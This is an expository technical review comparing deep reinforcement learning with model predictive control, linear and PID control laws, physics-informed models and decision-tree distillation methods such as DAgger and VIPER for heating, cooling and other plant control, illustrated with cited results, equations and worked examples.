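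*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) summarizes other building studies, which have conflicting results on whether deep RL or MPC is better. Over one simulated year, SAC saved 7.1 percent of energy and three types of MPC saved 7.2 to 8.4 percent. In a study of homes that shift their electricity use in response to prices, deep RL achieved on average 62 percent of MPC's cost saving. But RL beat a linear MPC in a system with several energy sources and realistic, imperfect predictions.

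### Weak baselines

RL often shows larger gains over rule-based controllers than over MPC. Rohrer and colleagues cite simulation studies in which RL reduced energy use or cost by 5 to 10 percent, 16 percent and 24.5 percent compared with a rule-based controller or a heating curve. A heating curve sets the heat pump's output from the current outdoor temperature alone, ignoring weather forecasts and electricity prices. Beating it shows that this extra information is useful, but a better rule might use it too. Rohrer and colleagues did not test their own network against a heating curve, so their result does not show how much a typical household would gain.

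The cooling trials by Luo and colleagues raise a similar doubt, because the baseline kept the tower water setpoint fixed, and a rule that varied it with the weather might have achieved some of the saving. In the commercial testbed, two different methods each cut energy use by about half, and a likely explanation is that the existing control was wasteful. The Indiana baseline was a constant setpoint, so the trial cannot show how much a programmable thermostat would have saved by lowering the temperature at night.

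A simple rule sometimes outperforms deep reinforcement learning. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, used Sinergym, a framework for training RL agents in simulated buildings. They tested the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 in a five-zone office and a two-zone data centre, in the climates of Arizona, New York and Washington. The reward gave equal weight to power use and to how many degrees the temperature was outside the comfort range. The rule for the office used one pair of setpoints from June to September and another for the rest of the year.

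In the office, this rule earned a higher reward than every RL agent in all three climates. SAC came closest, but it had trouble when the comfort range changed for the summer, and in one case it let the temperature fall about 2.4°C below the limit. The rule did better even though its summer setpoints of 26 and 29°C did not closely match the 23 to 26°C comfort range used for scoring. Manjavacas and colleagues later describe RL as matching the rule in simple buildings, which is generous given that no agent beat it.

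In the data centre, TD3 earned a higher reward than the rule in every climate. It used less power by letting temperatures run close to the upper limit, so it exceeded the limit more often, though by less than 0.7°C in the hot climate. Whether this is an improvement depends on how strict the limit is. The researchers think RL did better here because the control problem is more complex, with four setpoints instead of two. This is plausible, but two buildings are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of other differences, such as the quality of the two rules.

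Unequal tuning can also favour RL. Liebeskind and colleagues searched 128 hyperparameter configurations for each RL algorithm at each reward setting. For their conventional baseline, they used the PI controller (a PID without the derivative term) that came with the simulated building, and changed only its setpoint. The PI controller had no forecast of when the occupants would return, so it did not heat in advance. About half of its comfort violations fell within two hours of a change in the comfort limits. An operator could reduce these with a timer that starts the heating earlier. For larger buildings, a fairer baseline would be a well-designed standard control sequence, like those researchers have compared with distilled trees.

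### Models, forecasts and simulators

MPC works well only if its model is accurate, and accurate models take work to build. Mostafavi, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)*, cite an estimate that modelling can take up to 70 percent of the effort of setting up MPC in a building. They fitted three kinds of model to a one-room building in BOPTEST, a set of detailed building simulators for comparing controllers. On new data, a linear model's mean squared error was 44 times that of a simple neural network and about 360 times that of a network with memory.

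In a five-zone office, giving the network the last five control inputs and weather readings, instead of only the most recent ones, reduced the error by a factor of more than 30. A researcher who left out the earlier data could easily blame MPC for poor performance that the model caused.

The data for the office model came from a simulation that applied random control inputs for 600,000 steps of 15 minutes, or about 17 years. No owner would allow random control for that long in a real building. If the best model for MPC is itself a neural network, engineers can read the objective and the limits but not how the model makes its predictions, so MPC loses much of its appeal as a readable alternative.

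RL becomes more attractive as the available model gets worse. Schulte and colleagues cite a study of automatic cruise control in which RL performed about as well as MPC when the model's errors were small, and better when they were large. In another study, of a pendulum on a cart, MPC did better when engineers could remove the errors by measuring the system's parameters, but RL did better once the remaining errors passed a certain size. A comparison will therefore favour MPC if it gives MPC a perfect model, as in the simulated houses, and RL if it gives MPC a crude one.

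Forecasts can also distort the results. Both controllers in Rohrer and colleagues' simulation received the exact future temperature. Liebeskind and colleagues also used exact forecasts, but gave MPC more of them. Only MPC received the heat from people and appliances over the next 24 hours, and the RL agents' weather forecasts covered only five points over the next 12 hours. Real forecasts contain errors, and experiments with exact forecasts cannot show which method those errors would affect more.

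Testing on the training simulator is a larger problem for RL, because its policy has had a million or more steps to adapt to that simulator. Rohrer and colleagues tested on a new winter but in the same simulated houses, and kept the best of five training runs. Changing the conditions lowers performance. In Manjavacas and colleagues' simulated office, an agent trained in Arizona's climate did worse in Washington's (−0.258) than an agent trained there (−0.226). Training one agent on three climates in turn did not solve this, as the agent did best in the last climate and seemed to forget the others. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, so some of these gaps may reflect luck in training.

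MPC usually benefits from the simulator too. In Liebeskind and colleagues' experiment, the engineers fitted the MPC model to two weeks of data from the simulated house that MPC then controlled. The Indiana trial avoids this problem because both controllers learned from the real house, but they had much less data.

### How the price of comfort changes the result

A heating controller has to trade energy against comfort, and researchers have to decide how. One option adds a penalty to the energy used in each step:

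$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_k \left(\ell_k + w\,c_k\right)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the scaled energy use, $c_k$ is how many degrees the temperature is outside the comfort range, and $w$ is the weight on discomfort. The other option treats the comfort range as a hard limit and minimises energy subject to $c_k = 0$. Earlier comparisons usually used one option for RL and the other for MPC, so their results mixed the effect of the algorithm with that of this choice.

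Liebeskind and colleagues separated the two in a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They tried both options with MPC and with two RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG. They tested 12 values of $w$ between 0.02 and 2. The table gives average results from three 14-day test periods outside the summer. A violation of one degree-hour means the house was one degree outside the comfort range for an hour.

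| Controller | Comfort setting | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PI baseline | fixed margin above lower limit | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | penalty, $w=2$ | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | penalty, $w=2$ | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | penalty, $w=2$ | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC | hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | hard limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | hard limit | 2.76 | 12.7 |

With the same penalty, the three methods used nearly the same amount of energy. Switching to a hard limit raised energy use by 7 percent for MPC and by 30 to 33 percent for RL. No controller could always stay within the limit, because a test could begin with the house already outside the allowed temperature range and the plant had no cooling. The hard limit therefore acted as a very large penalty. For RL, the training procedure kept raising the penalty until it reached a cap of 100 chosen by the researchers, so the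 size of RL's increase in energy use depends partly on that cap.

The table shows how easily a comparison can mislead. For the same house and the same algorithms, a researcher who used the penalty for SAC and the hard limit for MPC would report that RL uses 8 percent less energy than MPC, while one who swapped them would report that MPC uses 23 percent less than RL.

A fairer method compares the whole range of trade-offs each controller can reach. When Liebeskind and colleagues did this, MPC matched or improved on 12 of 24 SAC results and 17 of 24 DDPG results in both energy and comfort. SAC matched or improved on 7 of 24 MPC results, and DDPG on 3. MPC did best in the two cold test periods and SAC in the mildest one. Overall, MPC had a modest advantage, some of which may come from its better forecasts.

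Results from a single penalty are hard to interpret unless the paper shows how they change with the penalty's size. In this house, energy use was most sensitive to $w$ between about 0.05 and 0.4. Researchers often choose such weights by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 RL studies that found 68 reward designs with weights chosen this way. The Indiana trial also penalized discomfort differently for the two controllers, which may partly explain why RL left the house colder. MPC adjusted its penalty every 12 hours to keep predicted dissatisfaction under 10 percent, while RL kept a fixed penalty in its reward.

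### Testing whether a plant needs RL

Schulte and colleagues propose a screening test to rule out RL before spending time on training. The test requires a model of the plant and recorded data. It assesses both how much the model's errors matter and whether a controller could learn to correct them.

The first part estimates the range of disturbances that would explain the difference between the model and the recorded data. It then simulates two MPC controllers many times under disturbances drawn from this range. The nominal controller assumes that there are no disturbances, and the other, called the oracle, knows all of them in advance. The knowledge advantage is the average share of the cost that the oracle avoids:

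$$\kappa = \text{average of}\left(1 - \frac{\text{cost of oracle MPC}}{\text{cost of nominal MPC}}\right)$$

If $\kappa$ is close to zero, even perfect knowledge would hardly help, so RL has little to gain. For the chemical reactor, $\kappa$ was 0.003. MPC's model had the wrong reaction rates, but the reactor changed slowly enough for MPC to correct the effects.

If $\kappa$ is high, the second part measures how strongly the model's prediction errors depend on the plant's state and the control input, and compares the result with the values that chance would produce. A controller can learn an error that always appears in the same part of the track, but it cannot learn to predict random noise, even though noise can do a lot of damage.

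Three versions of a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, show how the parts work together. With a little noise in the velocity, $\kappa$ was 0.11, which the researchers treat as low. With noise in all four measurements of the state, $\kappa$ was 0.88, but the errors had no pattern. In both cases, MPC beat every training run of the best RL algorithm. In the third version, where the model left out friction and an uneven track, $\kappa$ was 0.98 and the errors had a strong pattern. All five SAC runs beat MPC, with a cost about 8 percent lower on average, but PPO failed to learn the task. A positive result therefore means that RL is worth trying, but the choice of algorithm still matters.

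The test also correctly ruled out RL for the reactor and for a simulated quadrotor, so it was right in all five cases. In the four cases where RL brought no benefit, it took about 3 to 10 minutes and was 7 to 21 times faster than tuning and training the RL agents. But none of the five cases had a $\kappa$ between 0.11 and 0.88, so the results give little guidance on where to set the cutoff. The method also scales poorly. Estimating the disturbances took more than two hours for a system with ten measured outputs, and the chiller plants in the cooling trials supplied 50 sensor readings.

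For infrastructure, a low value of $\kappa$ is a strong reason to keep MPC, especially when its model consists of physical equations that an engineer can check. A high value with a clear pattern shows that the model is missing something, such as the friction on the track. An engineer may be able to identify what is missing and add it to the equations, so a neural policy isn't necessarily needed.

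## How far do linear and physics-based controllers get?

A linear law is about the shortest controller anyone can write down. It multiplies each sensor reading by a fixed number and adds up the results:

$$u = Kx + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of readings, $K$ holds one coefficient for every pair of reading and action, and $b$ is a constant.

### Reading a linear law

Suppose a chilled-water valve cools an office, and its controller uses the room temperature and the outdoor temperature in °C. With invented numbers, the valve opening in percent might be

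$$u = 20\,T_{\text{room}} + 2\,T_{\text{out}} - 460$$

Each extra degree in the room opens the valve by 20 percentage points, and each extra degree outdoors opens it by 2. At 23°C indoors and 30°C outdoors, the valve is 60 percent open. The constant −460 means nothing by itself, so engineers usually measure from a normal operating point:

$$u = 30 + 20\,(T_{\text{room}} - 22) + 2\,(T_{\text{out}} - 25)$$

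This is the same law, but now the constant is the valve opening on an ordinary day. An operator can check that both coefficients are positive, since more heat should bring more cooling.

Reading coefficients one at a time can still mislead. If the room has two thermometers, coefficients of 50 and −30 give the same valve opening as 20 and 0 when the thermometers agree, but a very different one when either drifts. Linear laws also become harder to interpret as they grow. One for the chiller plants in the cooling trials, with 50 readings and 12 actions, would have 600 coefficients.

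The example law also has a weakness that you can't see from its coefficients. If someone fills the office with computers and the valve has to be 50 percent open to hold the temperature on a 25°C day, the law opens it that far only when the room is at 23°C, so the room stays one degree too warm. The accumulated-error term in PID control removes this offset because it keeps growing until the error is gone.

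In one important case, no controller can do better than a linear one. Suppose the plant follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is random noise, and each step incurs a penalty of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, which is quadratic in the deviations and the control effort. This is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem. Under mild conditions, the best policy of any form, including a neural network, is $u_t = Kx_t$, and a standard equation gives $K$ from the four matrices. Real plants only approximate this model, usually near their normal operating point.

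### Linear policies for simulated robots

The best-known tests of linear policies against neural networks come from robotics. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues tested a linear policy on six standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which jointed figures learn to swim, hop, walk or run (*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, 2017). The policy computed motor torques directly from joint positions and velocities. They trained it with a natural policy gradient, which estimates how each coefficient affects the reward and limits how far the policy's behaviour changes in one update.

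Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used an even simpler method, augmented random search (ARS). It starts with every coefficient at zero and draws a set of random changes $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ to the whole matrix. For each change, it runs the policy twice, once with a little of the change added and once with the same amount subtracted, and compares the rewards $r$. It keeps the $m$ changes that produced the highest rewards and updates the matrix:

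$$K \leftarrow K + \frac{\alpha}{m\,\sigma_R}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[r(K+\nu\delta_i)-r(K-\nu\delta_i)\big]\,\delta_i$$

Here $\nu$ is the size of the trial changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ stops the steps from growing as the rewards become more variable. ARS also rescales each reading by its average and spread, so that a reading that varies between 90 and 100 does not dominate one that varies between −1 and 1. The resulting controller is still a linear law plus a constant.

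The table compares the two linear policies with neural networks trained by SAC and by TRPO, another deep RL algorithm. Mania and colleagues compared ARS and SAC after equal amounts of simulated experience. They read the SAC scores off published graphs.

| Task | Linear, natural gradient | Network, TRPO | Linear, ARS | Network, SAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | – | – |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
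| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 5,024 | about 11,500 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | – | – |

The linear policy scored much higher than TRPO on Swimmer, about the same on Hopper and Humanoid, and 6 to 14 percent lower on the other three tasks. On HalfCheetah, ARS scored less than half as much as SAC, so Mania and colleagues' conclusion that linear policies match complex neural networks is too strong for that task. Even their best linear policy on HalfCheetah, across all their settings, scored 6,722.

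Training was also unreliable. Across 100 random seeds, ARS succeeded about 70 percent of the time on most tasks but only 20 percent on Walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

### Why these scores transfer poorly to infrastructure

Several tasks award a bonus for not falling over. The humanoid earns 5 points for each step it stays upright, so one that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. This bonus may therefore account for much of the apparent tie on Humanoid. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training because ARS kept producing policies that stood still.

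The tasks also begin from nearly the same position every time. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push made their trained walker fall, and it could not get up. They then trained policies on harder versions, including some that began with the figure lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than a neural network. The best policy used 500 random features, each the sine of a random combination of all the readings, so nobody could interpret them. Controlling a plant is more like these harder versions, because heat waves and failed pumps push the plant into unusual states.

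Later work made the original results look less general. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained linear policies to imitate demonstrations. They did reasonably well on several locomotion tasks, but were not competitive on Ant or Humanoid within a reasonable training time. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey that draws on the ARS experiments, suggests that the benchmarks are easier than researchers believed and reward policies for exploiting the simulator's approximations. It notes that model predictive control had already kept the simulated humanoid upright in 2012, even with a poor model, and had produced better-looking gaits than popular RL methods.

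Linear control laws may suit buildings better than walking robots, because a room's temperature drifts slowly and usually settles by itself, while a robot's feet repeatedly strike the ground. But plants have delays and machines that switch on and off, which the locomotion tasks do not test.

Trial and error also takes far too long on a real plant. The fastest version of ARS needed about 2,000 runs to learn Hopper and 142,600 to learn Humanoid. At one run per day, that would take about five years for Hopper and 390 years for Humanoid. Mania and colleagues also tested ARS on an LQR problem with three readings, where the optimum is known. ARS found nearly optimal laws, but estimating $A$ and $B$ and calculating $K$ from them took orders of magnitude less data. An engineer who can fit a linear model to a plant therefore has little reason to search for a linear law by RL.

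### Using RL to tune a PID controller

The three constants of a PID controller, called gains, are harder to choose than to read, and engineers often tune them by hand. RL can tune them instead. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) treats the PID formula as a very small neural network whose weights are the gains. A separate deep network, called the critic, estimates the long-run reward of each action, and training adjusts the gains to increase that estimate. The critic is opaque, but the plant doesn't need it once training ends. Training can also start from gains that an engineer chose, so the controller need not behave erratically in the first trials. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) drops the critic and tunes the gains by simple random search.

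Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, applied the approach to physical equipment, using a PID controller as the trained policy. They present the work as a demonstration of how hard it is to move deep RL out of simulation, where it had achieved most of its good results.

Bad gains can make a stable plant oscillate, so tuning on live equipment needs a safeguard. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a reinforcement learning agent proposes gains within fixed limits and the plant runs with them. If a running measure of performance crosses a threshold set relative to a benchmark, the controller returns to known baseline gains. This limits the damage from bad gains, but the controller switches back only after performance has begun to suffer.

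Jesawada, Yerudkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design*, trained a policy more flexible than a PID controller, then converted it into PID gains because the gains are easier to interpret. They tested the result on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with disturbances and uncertain parameters. Such a conversion can lose performance wherever three constant gains cannot reproduce what the original policy did.

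The most detailed recent results come from language models that tune PID controllers. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 simulated processes with delays. A proposed tuning succeeded if the process settled within 5 percent of its setpoint, overshot by less than 15 percent and ended with an error below 1 percent. Two large commercial models, which could revise their proposals after seeing how the process responded, succeeded on 75 to 89 percent of the simpler processes and 77 to 79 percent of the others. A much smaller model, trained on examples, succeeded on its first proposal 86.5 percent of the time, and further training with RL raised this to 94 percent. The RL reward gave every unstable controller the lowest possible score, so good performance on other measures could not make up for instability.

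The examples came from a classical tuning rule that calculates gains from a known process model, so the small model largely learned to reproduce that rule. Any advantage over the rule would have to come from plants without a known process model, and a simulation of standard processes can't establish that. Because of the 6 percent of failures, somebody still has to check the gains before using them, which is possible because the output is only three numbers.

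A PID controller is no longer readable if a neural network keeps adjusting its gains during operation, as in Ma and Zhang's controller. The network has four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, so about 4,700 weights determine the three gains. Ma and Zhang report better tracking than other RL-tuned PID controllers in simulations and drone flights, so the continual tuning may be useful.

### Three ways to add physics

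Researchers can also build physical knowledge into the learning system. How much this helps people understand the controller depends on which part of the system contains the physics and which part still controls the plant.

**Learning inside an MPC controller.** Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020), in *Gnu-RL*, put a small predictive controller in the place where a deep RL agent has a neural network. They describe ordinary RL agents as opaque to experts, and their method needs only recorded data from the building's existing controller. Given a state, the program computes the MPC action $u^\star$ from a model with coefficients $\theta$ and compares it with what the existing controller did. To correct a difference, it has to know how the optimal action would move if each coefficient changed slightly:

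$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u^\star}\,\frac{\partial u^\star}{\partial \theta}$$

$L$ measures the error in the action. The second factor makes the MPC "differentiable", which lets training adjust the model through the optimiser. After imitating the old controller, Gnu-RL continues to learn from rewards in operation. Mulayim and colleagues found Gnu-RL unworkable in the Indiana house, and its successor, Ibex-RL, then controlled the house.

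An engineer can read the model's coefficients and the objective but, as with any MPC, cannot work out the plan by hand. The coefficients may also describe the building incorrectly, because training tunes them to produce good actions, and two physical errors can cancel out. This may partly explain why the Indiana controller's learned model had sunshine cooling the house.

**Differentiable predictive control.** This method uses the optimiser's objective for training and then leaves a neural network in charge. As Climate Change AI's *Learning to Control Buildings Like an Engineer* (2021) explains, researchers first fit a neural model of the building's thermal behaviour, with a structure guided by physics, to data from a detailed simulator. They then run a neural policy $\pi_\phi$ through this model for many steps and adjust it to minimise

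$$\sum_k \Big(\ell(x_k,u_k) + \text{penalty for breaking limits}\Big),\qquad u_k=\pi_\phi(x_k)$$

Because the model is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how each weight in the policy affects later temperatures and costs. The method can learn from small data sets and needs no optimisation while the plant runs. People can read the objective and the limits, and perhaps parts of the thermal model, but the policy that sets the temperatures is as opaque as any other neural network of its size.

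Penalties also discourage violations without preventing them. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) adds a step that moves the network's proposed action to an allowed one. In a simulated building, this largely kept the temperature within the comfort range, except when the equipment was at its limit. An operator could read the set of allowed actions, but could not tell why the network produced a particular one.

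**Physically consistent neural networks.** These are models of the building, and they split the predicted temperature into a physical part $E$ and a neural part $D$. A simple version for heating is

$$T_{k+1} = D_{k+1} + E_{k+1},\qquad E_{k+1} = E_k + a\,u_k - c\,(T_k - T_{\text{out},k}),\qquad a,c>0$$

The neural part takes inputs such as sunshine and the time of day, but not the heating power $u_k$, so more heating always raises the predicted temperature, whatever the network has learned. An ordinary network doesn't guarantee this, and in the cooling trials, early models' predictions hardly changed with the action.

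A person can read $a$ as the warming per unit of heat and $c$ as the loss per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. The neural part is still opaque, and so is any policy network trained on the model. Mulayim and colleagues list a 30-day trial in Switzerland in which a deep RL controller trained on such a model saved 26 to 32 percent of heating energy without reducing comfort. An earlier five-day trial in the same town, with an ordinary recurrent network as the simulator, saved 27 percent. The heating systems and test lengths differed, so we can't tell from the two trials whether physical consistency improved the controller.

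### Where linear laws fail

**Saturation.** A valve cannot open beyond 100 percent. At 26°C indoors and 35°C outdoors, the example law gives 130 percent, so the valve is already fully open and further warming has no effect on it. A controller with an accumulated-error term has a worse problem, called windup. The chiller PID from earlier has a gain of 20 percent per degree and an integral time of 2 minutes. If the water stays 2 degrees too warm for half an hour while the compressor runs at full power, the accumulated error grows by 60 degree-minutes, and that term alone reaches 600 percent. The compressor then keeps running at full power after the water cools. If the water stayed one degree too cold, the command would take about 48 minutes to fall below 100 percent.

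The usual remedy reduces or stops the accumulation while the equipment is at its limit. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* includes this correction in the controller and learns its strength along with the gains, so the control law remains readable. The controller cannot start cooling before a hot afternoon, because that requires a forecast.

**Long delays.** Suppose that at each step a controller subtracts $K$ times the measured error from the temperature, and nothing else changes the temperature. With an up-to-date measurement, the error dies out for any $K$ between 0 and 2. If the measurement is five steps old, the controller keeps correcting errors it has already fixed, and the temperature settles only if $K$ is below about 0.28. The delay lowers the limit on $K$ about sevenfold, and the weaker controller takes longer to correct disturbances.

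Adding past actions to the inputs helps, because the law can then account for cooling that has been ordered but has not yet taken effect. Bloor and colleagues describe a polymerisation controller whose designers added historical data to the state for this reason. The law can stay linear, but the two-sensor example with five past valve openings would have seven coefficients, and the five new ones are harder to interpret than the original two, which give the extra cooling per degree.

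A linear law might output a fractional number of machines, such as 1.4 chillers. Rounding gives one chiller, but if the output stays near 1.5, small fluctuations will repeatedly start and stop the second chiller. The chillers in the cooling trials could switch only once every two hours. MPC can plan around such limits, although Bloor and colleagues note that optimising over discrete choices can take a lot of computing.

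Engineers usually solve the problem with two thresholds. They might start the second chiller when the first exceeds 90 percent of its capacity, and stop the second when the average load of the two falls below 40 percent. Between these loads, the right action depends on whether the second chiller is already running. A linear law could take that as an input, but its output would still vary smoothly with the load, while the rule's output jumps at each threshold.

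## How is a neural policy turned into a decision tree?

Unlike a linear law, a decision tree can represent abrupt switches. The two-threshold rule for the second chiller, for example, is a small tree that an engineer wrote by hand. Distillation instead fits a tree to a neural network's decisions.

### Copying the teacher's decisions

In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the network controls a simulated plant while a program records each state and the action the network took. The CART algorithm then builds a tree from these records. It starts with all the records in one group, tries every threshold on every sensor, and splits the group at the threshold that best separates records with different actions. It splits each new group the same way until the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf gives the most common action among its records, or the average if the action is a number such as a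 setpoint.

Suppose a teacher ran two chillers in 300 of 1,000 records and one chiller in the other 700. The outdoor temperature was above 28°C in 280 of the 300 records, but in only 30 of the 700. A tree that always runs one chiller would make 300 errors. Testing whether the temperature is above 28°C would reduce this to 50, and a second test on the cooling load might remove most of the rest.

A tree that closely copies a policy can be very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applied this method to a team of agents with 50 inputs each, using 100,000 recorded decisions. The trees had about 1,800 leaves per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

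### Why small errors compound

A tree that matches the teacher in 99 percent of recorded states can still control the plant badly, because the records only contain states that the teacher reached. Suppose the tree runs a building for a day in $T = 96$ quarter-hour steps, with the cost of each step scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the tree would disagree with the teacher at step $t$ of a run controlled by the teacher, and let the average of these probabilities over the day be $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

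Until its first mistake, the tree has done exactly what the teacher would have done. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. That mistake may take the plant into a state for which the tree has no data, and in the worst case every later step then has the maximum cost. The damage from a first mistake is at most $T$, so

$$J(\text{tree}) - J(\text{teacher}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

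where $J$ is the expected cost of the whole day. With these numbers the bound is about 92. No day can cost more than 96, so the bound guarantees practically nothing.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that compounding errors lead to this quadratic growth. The bound reflects how some tasks actually behave. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case where each prediction in a sequence takes the previous prediction as an input. For an error rate of 1 percent and 96 steps, its formula gives about 27 expected mistakes, compared with about one if errors did not compound. Errors compound less in many plants. For example, a room that gets slightly too warm usually stays close to conditions in the records.

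Now suppose that the tree is wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the tree controls the first $t$ steps and the teacher controls the rest. Increasing $t$ by one hands a single decision from the teacher to the tree, which adds at most $u$ times the probability that the tree gets that decision wrong. Adding up all the steps gives

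$$J(\text{tree}) \;\le\; J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

If the teacher can undo any mistake within an hour, $u$ is about 4 and the bound is about 3.8 instead of 92. But if one mistake can shut down a compressor for the rest of the day, $u$ is close to 96 and the improvement disappears. $\varepsilon$ also refers to different states in the two bounds. It is harder for the tree to be right 99 percent of the time in the states it reaches itself, and the training data have to include those states.

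### Collecting corrections with DAgger

Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects such data. Applied to trees, it works as follows:

1. The teacher runs the simulated plant, and CART fits a first tree to its decisions.
2. The tree runs the plant, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The program asks the teacher which action it would take in each of these states.
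4. The program adds the answers to all the earlier data, and CART fits a new tree to the whole set.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineer keeps the tree that does best in separate tests.

For example, the first tree might let the tower water warm to 35°C, a temperature it never reached under the teacher's control. The algorithm then adds the teacher's action for that state, perhaps running the fans at full speed, to the training data, so the next tree can include a rule for it.

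A neural network can supply actions for millions of states with little computation, whereas a human operator would soon tire. Those actions may be poor, because a state that is new to the tree can be new to the network too. Step 2 also needs a simulator, unless the owner is willing to let an unfinished tree run the real plant. In early rounds, the network can make some of the decisions so that a poor first tree doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states, although Ross and colleagues report that the version without this mixing often works best.

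Their theory guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the policies satisfies the second bound with a constant added. Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average error that any permitted policy could achieve on the collected data. If the engineer permits only trees with eight leaves and the teacher's behaviour is complicated, that error can remain large no matter how many rounds are run.

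### VIPER: weighting costly mistakes

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, but some matter much more than others. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), the algorithm VIPER also uses the teacher's estimates of long-run return. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher from then on, and $V^*(s)$ is the return from following the teacher throughout. Each state gets a weight equal to the loss from the worst possible action:

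$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

VIPER collects data the same way DAgger does. In each iteration, it samples a new training set from this data, picking records with probability proportional to $w(s)$, and fits a tree to the sample with CART.

A two-state example with invented numbers shows the effect. Returns are negative because they represent costs.

| State | Records | $Q^*$, one chiller | $Q^*$, two chillers | Teacher's choice | Weight |
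|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Mild afternoon | 90 | −10 | −11 | one | 1 |
| Start of a heat wave | 10 | −45 | −15 | two | 30 |

Suppose the tree has reached its size limit and a single leaf has to cover both the 90 mild afternoons and the 10 heat waves. With plain copying, the leaf runs one chiller, which matches 90 of the 100 records. Each of the 10 mistakes adds 30 to the loss, for a total of 300. With VIPER's weights, the mild afternoons count for $90 \times 1 = 90$ and the heat waves for $10 \times 30 = 300$, so the leaf runs two chillers. This matches only 10 records, but each of the 90 mistakes adds only 1 to the loss, for a total of 90. Fidelity falls from 90 to 10 percent, while the loss falls by 70 percent. If the tree has room for another test, the weights make CART more likely to use it to separate the heat waves from the mild afternoons.

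Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for a task laid out as a corridor. A policy that always goes left differs from the best policy in only one state but earns no reward, while one that always goes right differs in almost every state yet earns nearly the maximum.

With more than two actions, the weight can overstate how much a state matters. A state gets a high weight if switching off all the chillers would be disastrous, even if the tree is only undecided between two harmless setpoints. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by giving every action its own penalty when choosing splits. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), which deals with overloaded language-model services, likewise measures the loss from the action the tree actually picks, weighted by how often each state occurs.

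The weights also depend on good estimates of $Q^*$. Networks trained by policy-gradient methods such as PPO do not provide these estimates, so VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to each action. This measures the teacher's confidence, which can be high even when the choice hardly affects the energy bill.

### The guarantee that trees lose

For some kinds of student, Bastani and colleagues prove a better bound than DAgger's. It replaces $uT\varepsilon$ with $T\varepsilon_w$, where $\varepsilon_w$ is a weighted error rate, so frequent mistakes in unimportant states add little to it. The proof needs a learning method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Such methods exist when the loss is a convex function of the student's parameters, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. A decision tree's loss is not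 convex, so the bound does not cover VIPER's trees.

CART does not fill this gap because it is greedy. It picks each test for its immediate improvement and never revises it. For example, a damper should open when the room is too warm and it is cold outside, or when the room is too cold and it is warm outside. If the four combinations of room and weather are equally common, knowing only one of the temperatures does not help predict the right action. Testing either one first therefore brings no immediate improvement by CART's measure, although a tree with two levels of tests would always choose correctly.

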